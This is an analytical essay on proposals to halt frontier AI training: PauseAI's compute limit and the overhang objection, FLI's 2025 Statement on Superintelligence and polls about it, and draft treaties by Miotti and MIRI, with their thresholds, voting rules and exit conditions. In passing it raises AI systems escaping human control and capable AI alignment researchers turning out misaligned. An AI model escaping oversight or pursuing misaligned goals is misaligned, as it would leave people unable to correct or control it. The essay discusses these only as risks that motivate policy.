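Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took fifty times as much computation as PauseAI's limit allows, the largest estimate published for any model as of September 2025. At the recent rate of growth, training computation increases fiftyfold in roughly two and a half years. A model trained with a tenth of Grok 4's computation would still use five times the limit.

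PauseAI's limit would go further than a pause in the usual sense of stopping where one is, because it would forbid developers to repeat training runs that several of them have already completed. It is unclear what should then happen to the models they have released, since neither the 2024 nor the 2025 version requires developers to withdraw them.

Under one possible rule, released models would stay in use, but nobody could train another of that size. This would be the simplest rule to apply, but it would protect the companies that already have such models, since newcomers could not lawfully match them. The agency would also have to decide whether further tuning of an old model counts as training.

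Alternatively, the agency could use its separate power over deployment. PauseAI would allow deployment only of models that independent testers judge to have no dangerous capabilities. If a treaty extended that test to products already on sale, the agency could order a company to switch off a model that failed. It could not recall a model whose parameters the developer had published for download. PauseAI warns against relying fully on such tests.

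Raising the limit to the level of the largest existing model would remove the anomaly, but PauseAI wants to keep the limit low because it believes the chance of an AI catastrophe soon is already large enough to justify stopping. A low limit also leaves a margin for better algorithms, and the benchmark score is meant to catch smaller models that such algorithms make dangerous. To apply the benchmark, the agency would have to predict a model's score before training, which PauseAI admits is hard.

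### Guaranteed safety and democratic control

PauseAI wants the halt to last "until we know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control". This sets two separate conditions, safety and democratic control.

The group has described the safety condition in several ways. In the 2024 and 2025 versions, somebody must be able to guarantee that a model is safe. In its discussion of how a pause might go wrong, PauseAI asks in one place for "provably safe AI" and in another for a "broad consensus" that people know how to develop frontier models safely. Experts could reach a consensus without a proof, so the second wording might let developers resume years earlier than the first. In its March 2026 charter, PauseAI (2026) calls for a pause "until binding international safety standards are in place". Governments could meet that condition by agreeing on standards, even if researchers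 still had no reliable way to control a superintelligence.

The wording also affects whether the halt would be temporary. In its charter, PauseAI denies that it is asking for AI development to stop permanently. But in the 2024 and 2025 versions, the group accepts that researchers may never solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably do what people intend. In that case, it says, "we should never allow training of such systems". The pause would then become a permanent ban on the most powerful general models.

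A guarantee is also a stricter standard than people apply to almost any other technology. In the forum discussion *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing*, one contributor would accept about a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction for each new GPT model, and guesses that GPT-5 posed roughly that risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive gives the same figure as the limit on an individual member of the public's yearly risk of death, but a 1 in 10,000 risk of killing everyone means an expected 800,000 deaths per model in a world of eight billion people. Nobody can measure such a probability well, but an agency with a numerical limit would at least know what to estimate. If it had to demand a guarantee instead, it would probably either refuse every application or quietly choose a tolerable risk of its own.

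On the second condition, PauseAI holds that no single company or country should control a superintelligence, so the approval of an elected American government would not be enough. An international agency would not be democratic in the ordinary sense either, because its members would include unelected governments. The coalition veto of April 2026 comes closest to a procedure for meeting this condition, since it lets states refuse a system that has met the safety condition. The veto would protect countries from having to live with a superhuman system built to someone else's values, but it would also let a group of authoritarian governments hold up a safe system because it answered questions about them truthfully.

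### The argument that a pause would backfire

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made the best-known case against a pause in her 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*. She argues partly from hardware. Between 2006 and 2021, the computation that a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years. If that continues while training stops, a dollar buys

$$2^{t/2.5}$$

times as much after $t$ years, which is 16 times after ten years and 256 times after twenty. Developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended, so capabilities would jump. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* explains the danger: gradual progress lets people find and fix faults in fairly simple systems before they face much more powerful ones.

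Researchers call this an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses the word for the extent to which leading developers could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they were free to. Its size depends heavily on what companies do during the pause. Over three years, Belrose's doubling rate gives a 2.3-fold increase in computation, about what frontier training runs have recently gained every six months. A commenter on the post *Against argument from overhang risk* gets a 64-fold increase by assuming three new generations of chips, each able to do four times as much as the last. If developers kept expanding at the recent rate of fivefold a year, they would end the pause with 125 times as much computation, the same as they would have had without a pause, but they could start using it all at once.

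The low end looks more plausible for a strict pause, because a company has little reason to pay for a giant training cluster that it may not use. But it would still buy chips to serve customers, and could later use them for training. Historical examples offer little guidance. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* examines the size of navies between the world wars, when treaties limited warships, and finds signs of an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but for no other great power.

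PauseAI calls the overhang "a serious concern", although it sees strong arguments that an overhang is unlikely. It mainly replies that nobody should lift the pause until people know how to build safe AI, including on the more advanced hardware. If the pause holds that long, this answers Belrose. But a pause can also end because a government falls or a treaty collapses, and developers would then get the extra computation without having solved the safety problem.

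PauseAI's other reply is to pause "relevant compute improvements" as well. Its proposal raises the possibility of limits on chip design, chip-printing machines, and the publication of more efficient training methods. These limits would shrink the overhang, but they would also extend the rule from a small number of training runs to an entire industry and a field of science. PauseAI concedes that limits on algorithms would be harder to enforce, since hardware is easier to trace than software. In 2025 it suggested suppressing publications about more efficient training with the methods used against illegal pornography. In April 2026 it instead cited biosecurity, where it believes limits on publishing dangerous research have worked well.

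Belrose also expects that alignment research would enter another "winter" during a pause, in which plausible but false ideas become orthodoxy because no experiment refutes them. She thinks this has happened before, citing the idea that AIs will rigidly maximise some fixed goal. PauseAI answers that the agency it proposes could approve certain training runs, so researchers could learn from bigger systems if they could assure that those systems were safe. This is partly circular, since researchers might need the bigger systems to find out how to do that. Belrose's objection is somewhat weaker now than in 2023, because developers have since trained dozens of models above $10^{25}$ FLOP, and researchers could still study the ones they can access during a halt to new training. A pause would mainly hold back research on questions that arise only in more capable models.

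Leicht makes a more recent version of the objection in *Press Play To Continue*, arguing that supporters of moratoria are wrong about the politics even if they are right about the risks. PauseAI accepts part of this. It expects its lobbying to push policy in a general direction without determining the details, and it says a purely national pause, or an international one with poor enforcement, could be worse than none. Its remedy is to be clear and consistent about what it wants. That seems weak protection, because legislators would write the compromise and PauseAI would have no vote on it.

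### Why PauseAI has asked America to act alone

Despite that warning, PauseAI opens the 2024 and 2025 versions by saying that individual countries "can and should implement this measure right now", and names the United States, or specifically California, as the most important place to start. It then says that nobody can expect a country to give up its competitive advantage for long if others do not pause. In its *Theory of Change*, PauseAI goes further and does not expect any single country to pause at all.

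PauseAI says it singles out the United States and California because virtually all the leading AI companies are based in the United States. One legislature could therefore stop most of the training runs PauseAI worries about, without waiting years for a treaty. PauseAI also cites polls in which 64% to 69% of Americans support a pause. On this view, a national law is a stopgap, but PauseAI does not say how long the United States should wait for other countries to join.

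Some people outside PauseAI would accept a national pause even without an international agreement. The essay *We're not ready* calls an American moratorium on training runs above the level of the day's best models "probably a good thing", even with weak enforcement at home, no progress abroad and no limits on hardware or algorithms. PauseAI fears that such a law would let a less cautious country build the first human-level AI. Which view is right depends largely on how far ahead American developers are and how much safety work anyone would do with the time gained.

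PauseAI's leaders have changed how they describe their demand. Da Rui and Fournes wrote in about June 2026 that the group asks for a binding treaty and "never a unilateral pause". They worry that the public will otherwise hear a call for the West to stop while China wins. The change makes the demand more coherent, but it still depends on the American and Chinese governments. PauseAI has little influence over either, since it has no organised presence in Asia and a separate organisation campaigns in the United States. One commenter on their post guesses that a treaty is three times as likely to succeed if it starts with American policymakers as with Australian ones, but admits having no evidence for this figure.

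PauseAI has had more access in Europe. It held a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026. According to da Rui and Fournes, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the Parliament, afterwards suggested extending the code of practice that accompanies the Act towards conditional restrictions on developing models beyond certain capability thresholds.

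## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and its two conditions

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its next call for a halt, the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should stay in force until two conditions hold. There must be a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the project must also have "strong public buy-in". FLI's website now dates the press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), to March 2026, but Bloomberg Law published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) on the day of the launch.

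By 26 July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had counted 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 collected by the campaign group Ekō, which ran the same petition. Most people had signed by the end of October 2025, when the count was already close to 65,000, according to FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The statement says little about implementation, which made it easier for such different people to sign, but they turned out to disagree about what it meant.

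### A level of capability and no end date

In 2023 FLI asked developers to pause work on more capable models for at least six months. The Statement would prohibit only superintelligence, so developers could keep training better models below that level. The prohibition has no time limit, and public support is a separate condition for lifting it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the Statement's loudest critics do not expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they are right, he argues, any reasonable version of the ban would barely affect AI development in that time.

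FLI has defined superintelligence in two ways. The paragraph above the Statement defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The press release defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, which is a much lower bar. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a recorded debate, Ball imagines an AI that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, writes better software and legal arguments than anybody, and speeds up AI research. Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, expects such a system by about 2030 and thinks it need not be dangerous. The system could well count as superintelligence under the press release's definition but not under the Statement's.

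Mowshowitz reads the Statement more broadly, as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of directly creating a superintelligence. A regulator could apply this standard before a training run, unlike a capability test, but someone would have to estimate the chance and decide what counts as substantial.

One commenter on his post, who had signed the statement, wanted the prohibition to start earlier, at AI that matches people. The commenter argued that a developer with such a system could make it superhuman just by adding hardware or running many copies. Another commenter replied that there was not yet enough agreement for an earlier start. If the first commenter is right, preventing superintelligence would require stopping developers well short of it, which would make the prohibition more like an ordinary pause.

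### Whose consensus

FLI does not say which scientists must agree, how anyone would measure their agreement, or who would announce it. The wording also requires them to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, not only that somebody knows how to do it. They would therefore have to predict whether particular developers will use a safe method carefully.

A government could survey researchers or request a finding from a standing panel, perhaps one like the group behind the *International AI Safety Report*. The results could differ. If 85% of surveyed researchers called a design safe, most people would probably accept that as broad consensus. But if the panel required unanimity, a few determined members could block the finding for years.

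Agreement about the evidence would not guarantee agreement about safety either. Two scientists might both put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and still disagree about whether that is safe. Mowshowitz wants the risk to be very low but not zero. Scientists who judge safety would therefore also be deciding how much danger everyone else should accept, which is a political judgment.

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, wants the judges to be independent scientists with no financial stake. This would exclude many of the people who know frontier models best, because they work for the companies. Including them would give the companies some influence over when the prohibition ends, although a researcher's opinion can't always be predicted from their employer. For example, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger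 said in September 2026 that AI had a more than 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade.

Ball's more basic objection is that nobody can establish by speculation whether a superintelligence is safe. He argues that researchers have to build at least large parts of it and test them in a constrained setting. A prohibition would either prevent this research, so that consensus could never form, or reserve it for an approved group, which would then have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. Ball said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had just called for never building superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory and former OpenAI employee, who had assumed the conditions were a concession to people like Ball.

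Another participant, whom Mowshowitz calls Simeon, replied that governments already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power, and that developers can prove safety before they build. Mowshowitz doubts that anybody could prove a superintelligence safe. Ball's objection, like Belrose's objection to a pause, applies mainly to dangers that do not show up in weaker models, which the Statement would let developers keep training.

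### Whose buy-in

"Strong public buy-in" could mean support in a poll, a parliamentary vote or a referendum. A poll is cheap, but its result depends on the wording and may change within months. A parliament can change the law, though its members can vote against what most of their constituents want. A referendum gives a definite answer, but the United States, where most of the leading developers are, has no procedure for a national one. FLI also does not specify which country's public must agree, and Americans are only about 4% of the world's population.

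Whether the prohibition ends can depend on which public is counted. Suppose that in 2035, 95% of independent researchers agree that a company will build a particular system safely. Americans favour going ahead by 70% to 30%, but most people in India and Europe are opposed because they expect to lose their jobs. The scientific condition is met. The prohibition ends if only the American public counts, but stays if the whole world does. More safety research would not resolve the disagreement, because the opponents already accept that the system is safe.

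Suppose instead that large majorities everywhere want the system because its developer promises it will cure cancer, but a third of the researchers expect to lose control of it. The public buy-in is strong but there is no scientific consensus, so the prohibition stays even though most voters want it lifted. Scientists and the public would each have a veto over superintelligence. In practice the scientists' veto would be weaker, because the legislature could repeal the prohibition after the next election unless a treaty or constitution prevented this.

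The statement makes public buy-in a condition for lifting the prohibition, but not for imposing it. A government could therefore impose the prohibition without asking the public. After that, people with no opinion would in effect count against development, whereas now they in effect count in favor of it.

### FLI's own poll

FLI released a survey with the Statement to show that buy-in was lacking. The polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents first read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks, and they rated reasons for and against developing it. For example,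 59% considered competition with other countries a good reason to develop it, and 66% considered possible human extinction a good reason not to.

In the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), three results stand out:

- 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it
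- 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 12% opposed strong regulation
- 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", which FLI equates with the status quo

In a separate question, 64% also supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

The press release describes the first 64% as people who want to wait for scientific agreement. But 30% of all respondents said never, which leaves about 34% who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe. Another 16% were already content with development under current conditions, and Bryson Gillette classed a further 16% as ambiguous. If scientists reached a consensus and won over everyone in the last two groups as well as those waiting for proof, support would reach

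$$34\%+16\%+16\%=66\%.$$

This is just under two-thirds, a common threshold for a strong majority. People who say "never" today may change their minds, but on these figures scientific consensus would not automatically produce strong buy-in.

Tegmark's claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" is based on everyone outside the 5% who chose the fastest option. That includes people who were unsure and people who were happy for companies to proceed through normal business processes. The 16% who were content with current conditions are a fairer measure of support for the status quo, though still a small minority.

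When asked who should decide whether and how to develop such AI, respondents put international scientific organisations first, national regulators a close second and technology companies fourth. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports the results of a similar question put to 1,001 registered voters in December 2025. The technology industry came first with 28%, just ahead of state governments (26%) and Congress (24%). The reported answers do not include scientific organisations, which may explain much of the difference.

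### Polls that mention a price

Support for caution might collapse once people hear what they would have to give up for it. Three independent polls asked respondents to choose between the two: the Axios Harris poll in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), the Fox News poll, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults reported by The Straits Times.

| Poll | Chose caution | Chose speed |
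|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 (The Daily Beast) | 77%: get AI right, even if progress is slower | 23%: advance quickly, despite errors |
| Fox News, December 2025 | About 80%: develop AI carefully to manage the risks | About 20%: advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 (The Straits Times) | 73%: ensure that AI is safe and responsible | 23%: stay ahead of the rest of the world |

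The polling firm Change Research put the trade-off to voters more bluntly. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed preferred stricter rules even if the lead in AI might pass to China. Support for caution therefore seems to persist when a poll mentions the downside, at least when the downside is hypothetical.

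It is much less clear that people want a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults CBS News and YouGov questioned in September 2026 wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow it down, but most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China, and it may be impossible to do both. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called slowing down a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or did not answer. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from October in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly.

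None of these questions was about superintelligence. In September 2023, 63% of 1,118 Americans told YouGov that regulation should actively prevent it, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*. Three years later, Data for Progress found 68% of likely voters in favour of pausing advanced AI and permanently prohibiting superintelligence, with 25% against, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Both polls deserve some caution, because the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned the first and Data for Progress is a progressive firm, but their results lean the same way as those of FLI's survey. All these polls are American, so they don't measure buy-in anywhere else.

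### A ban or a safety rule

Signatories disagree about what they asked for. Stuart Russell said in the press release that the statement "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. Mary-Anne Williams, a professor at UNSW Sydney who also signed, described the statement in Asia Times as an "unequivocal call for a global ban".

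Russell's reading covers the scientific condition but not the public one. A developer can satisfy a safety rule by making its product safe, but under the Statement even a safe superintelligence would stay illegal until the public wanted it. Williams's description is closer to the text but omits that the ban could end.

Ball objected that any real ban would require a legal definition of superintelligence, and that a bad definition would outlaw useful systems. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 later included an attempt at one. In Shapira's debate, Tegmark answered Ball that the law would not need to define superintelligence. Companies would have to show an "FDA for AI", modelled on the American drug regulator, that a powerful system would not, for instance, escape control or help terrorists make bioweapons. Independent experts would then accept or reject the evidence. Ball said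 this was a licensing regime, not a ban, and Tegmark did not disagree.

Such a regulator would solve much of the problem of definition and give the Statement a body to make the decision, which it lacks. But Tegmark mostly described approval before a company sells or releases a system, while the Statement calls for a ban on development. His example of nuclear reactors fits better, because he says a company must show that the risk of a meltdown is low enough before it may start building.

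Ball doubted that the regulator would limit itself to catastrophic risks. He argued that established industries would press it to block systems that threatened jobs, and that AI is so general that almost every industry would have a reason to try. Blocking a system to protect jobs would be legitimate under the Statement, because the public could refuse its consent for any reason. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to protect workers, and about as many said the same about keeping AI under human control.

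Tegmark also answered the charge of vagueness by saying that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. Another difference is that legislators who set the working age too low can raise it the following year, but if the signatories are right about the danger, they may not get a chance to correct a limit on AI that they set too high.

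Enforcement drew the harshest criticism. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) called the effort futile and potentially dangerous. Ball argued that without global coordination somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that a global body strong enough to prevent this would be worse. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can first establish that they share a goal and work out the plans later, and asked why even the version Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Mowshowitz also rejected the choice between an unchecked world authority and building superintelligence at the first opportunity, but he did not describe a third option in detail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligence to be fatal, has described one in a draft treaty.

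## Treaty drafts that would halt large training runs

In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in TIME magazine that the six-month pause proposed in that year's open letter was too short, and he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Several people have since tried to write such a moratorium as a treaty. A treaty has to specify details that a letter can leave vague, such as who counts the computation, who votes, and what happens to a country that refuses to sign. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

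### A cap that any two countries could start

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) contains one of the first full treaty drafts. Member countries would forbid AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold of $10^{24}$ FLOP. For systems between that and a Danger Threshold of $10^{21}$ FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits, information security and predictions of dangerous capabilities. The treaty would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, however little computation it took to build them.

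The moratorium would apply to "possession and use" as well as development, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw and delete GPT-4, which had been on sale for eight months when Miotti's draft appeared. MIRI's *Summary* of its own later draft lists GPT-4 as the first model estimated to have taken more than $10^{25}$ FLOP to train, ten times Miotti's limit.

The treaty would take effect sixty days after a second country ratified it. Two countries without any AI industry could therefore bring it into force, though it would bind only them. The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds, but Miotti gives no voting rule for these meetings. He also leaves the parties to negotiate later, "in good faith", over the international agency that would enforce the treaty.

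This agency would study how to control powerful AI and could lift the moratorium once it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build superintelligence. It would therefore do the research, judge the results and, if satisfied, presumably build the system. If the negotiations failed, only the yearly meeting could change the limit.

Other drafters would also let an international laboratory train models that companies may not. Scholefield and colleagues describe two such plans. Tolga Bilge would let only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory do training runs above $10^{23}$ FLOP, and would ban all runs above $2.5\times10^{25}$. Miotti and Wasil elsewhere proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium for runs above $10^{24}$. A joint laboratory would give safety researchers large models to study during a halt. But the governments that were supposed to prevent the most dangerous work would be in charge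 of it.

### Free, monitored and forbidden runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft treaty from MIRI. It has fifteen articles, with commentary on each, and sorts training runs by size.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP | Anyone may do it without permission |
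| Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above $10^{24}$ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Forbidden above $10^{23}$ FLOP |

The lowest limit is meant to spare hobbyists. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about \$500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. If the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, at which each can do about $1.98\times10^{15}$ operations a second, and achieve half their full speed, they reach the limit in

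$$\frac{10^{22}}{16\times1.98\times10^{15}\times0.5}\approx6.3\times10^{5}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about a week. Reaching $10^{24}$ FLOP would take them two years.

Before a monitored run, the developer would hand over its training code, give officials supervised access to its data, and estimate how much computation the run would use. Inspectors would check that the run used only techniques on an approved list. During training, officials could ask for copies of the model and pause the run if they found something worrying. The agreement's technical body could exempt activities such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving cars, even above $10^{24}$ FLOP.

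Scher and colleagues, unlike Miotti, would let people keep using existing models. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than the limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP. Anyone can download many of these, so governments couldn't recall them but could stop developers from improving them with large amounts of training. Like PauseAI's limit, this one would protect the companies that already have such models. Grok 4, for example, was trained with about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, 500 times the limit.

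Scher and colleagues call these numbers guesses. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and they want a margin for better algorithms. The limits apply to single runs, so a developer could divide a large job into many runs, each under $10^{22}$ FLOP, and the articles contain no rule for adding them up. The ban on using chips for prohibited training might cover this, but a final text would need to say so.

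### Why a fixed cap loosens every year

Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability threefold each year. After $t$ years, a run at a fixed cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP therefore achieves what would have taken $10^{24}\times3^{t}$ FLOP at the start. After three years, that is

$$10^{24}\times3^{3}=2.7\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

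A training run at the treaty's fixed compute cap now achieves 27 times as much, so it would be equivalent to one well above the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP. In a little under six years, a run within the cap would match Grok 4's training run.

Countries could lower the cap to compensate, as Miotti expected them to. To keep capability constant, they would have to cut it by two-thirds every year. In just over four years, the cap would fall from $10^{24}$ to $10^{22}$ FLOP, the amount MIRI would let anybody use without permission. Soon after, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

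Their agreement therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, let developers spread training over many small sites, or improve AI chips. A division of the technical body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "banned" work, which nobody could do, fund, teach or publish. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

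The threefold rate is an average from years in which the field was growing and had more and more computation for its experiments, so progress would probably slow during a halt even if all research stayed legal. But progress can also come in sudden jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Another such jump could make a carefully chosen cap too high within months.

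A research ban would be harder to enforce than a cap because research can be done without a data centre. But Scher and colleagues point out that few people are involved, estimating that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are essential to building frontier models. Officials could interview these people, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. That might stop a large project, but they concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could work on a different approach to AI undetected.

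The ban would also raise problems under free speech law in the United States. The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. American courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The government sued The Progressive in 1979 to stop it publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. AI research is a much larger field than bomb design and far more of it is already public, so a court might well be less willing to accept such secrecy.

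MIRI has already narrowed the treaty's limits on research. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That draft would restrict any improvement to the methods for building frontier models and all research into AI other than machine learning, and it would let officials monitor researchers' whereabouts. The November agreement covers only work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. This would allow more research, but officials would have to judge in advance which ideas are material, and even the inventors of the transformer might not have known that theirs was.

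### A veto each for Washington and Beijing

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern MIRI's agreement. It would act unanimously, and either member could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff who run the agreement from day to day. The Council would appoint the body's head, the Director-General, for four years.

Scher and colleagues explain that the two countries lead in AI and that a small council can react faster. Their earlier draft would have shared power much more widely through a new International Superintelligence Agency.

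| Decision | Earlier draft | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council | 15 countries: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones | The United States and China, who may admit others |
| Changing a FLOP threshold | Majority vote | Both must agree |
| Appointing the Director-General | Two-thirds vote | Both must agree |
| Exempting an activity from the limits | Two-thirds vote | The technical body, unless either country vetoes it |
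| Inspecting a suspected site | Majority vote | Both must agree |
| Amending the treaty | No party may object | Both must agree |
| No answer to a request for a monitored run | Counts as approval after 30 days, unless the agency asks for more time | The run may not start |

Both versions let the Director-General change thresholds immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. If somebody discovered a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, the Director-General could cut the limit from $10^{24}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOP that day. Under the later draft, the old limit would return on day 31 unless the United States and China both wanted to keep the new one. Under the earlier draft, eight votes out of fifteen would always be enough to keep it, and six could be enough if only ten members attended.

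MIRI's unanimity rule probably makes its treaty easier to sign than the earlier voting rule did, but harder to keep up to date. Under unanimity, neither the United States nor China can tighten or loosen the limits alone. But algorithms may keep improving while the two disagree, and an unchanged limit would then allow more capable models each year. A deadlock would therefore favour whichever country wanted looser limits. The earlier voting rule avoids this, but it would let ten or so other countries decide how much computation American and Chinese companies may use, which neither government is likely to accept.

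Other countries would lose influence. India or Brazil could join the November agreement and then have to accept amendments it had no vote on. The Council would invite all parties to a review conference every three years and could consult selected countries in between, but it would not have to follow their advice. Any government could refuse to join, but it would then lose access to AI chips.

### Ending the halt

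MIRI's agreement has no end date, and the halt could last decades. None of its fifteen articles contains a condition for lifting the limits. Scher and colleagues discuss such conditions only in the accompanying report. They suggest that alignment researchers should first have a record of solving problems for years and agree that their methods work for superintelligence. They also want strong controls against misuse and a single development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

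This leaves the draft open to the criticism that it has no exit plan. Suppose that by 2045 most alignment researchers believe they can build a superintelligence safely. Washington agrees and wants to resume, but Beijing refuses. The draft has no article that Washington could invoke, so the limits stay. Beijing might accept the science but fear that an American company would finish first. Each country that joined the Council would add another veto. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence makes scientists' agreement essential, but the draft gives them no formal say.

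MIRI intends the halt to end. The last two of the six stages it sketches are solving the problems of superintelligence and then building it safely. One reason to keep the conditions for ending the halt out of the articles is that nobody can yet write a reliable test for a safe superintelligence, and a bad test with the force of law might oblige countries to resume too early. But the drafters could have named a body to report regularly on whether the conditions hold, and required the Council to vote on its findings. Governments would keep their vetoes but would have to use them openly.

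The halt might also slow the research needed to end it, an objection Dean Ball raised to the Statement. MIRI's agreement allows experiments below $10^{22}$ FLOP, and its exemption for safety evaluations might allow some very large ones. But a new method for making models safer is often a new method of training them, and above $10^{22}$ FLOP a developer could use only techniques on the approved list. The effect on safety research would depend heavily on how quickly officials added new techniques to that list.

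Some researchers hope to shorten a halt by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues think this might work if developers were much more cautious than they are today. They would not rely on it, because the first systems as capable as human researchers might be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones might be misaligned. Scher and colleagues argue for a halt lasting decades mainly because nobody knows how long the work will take, though they say even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially.

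A country could withdraw from the treaty by giving twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could still take action against it.

### Stopping only when tests find a danger

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would allow large training runs unless they were judged to pose an unacceptable risk. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a compute threshold. Developers above it would have to submit to audits of their models, security and management, and the institutes would test each model at intervals during training. If the institutes concluded that a model posed an unacceptable risk, member countries would have to make sure that its development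 paused. The treaty would not ban all training above a fixed size or exempt an international laboratory.

The idea of a pause triggered by tests goes back at least to 2023, when *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed a scheme among developers in which the results of tests for dangerous capabilities determine whether work on a model may continue.

MIRI's agreement would bar a training run of $5\times10^{25}$ FLOP without a special exemption, whereas the conditional treaty would let the run start and have the institutes examine the model during training. If the model turned out to be harmless, the developer could finish it and the public would get the benefits. But if the tests missed a danger, the dangerous model would already exist.

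Scher and colleagues give this last possibility great weight. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains models, which requires much more intrusive inspections. In August 2025 they thought existing models could not contribute much to building superintelligence, so limits on training would be enough. That judgement is now more than a year old, and as models become more useful for AI research, MIRI's limits on training can achieve less without controls on use.

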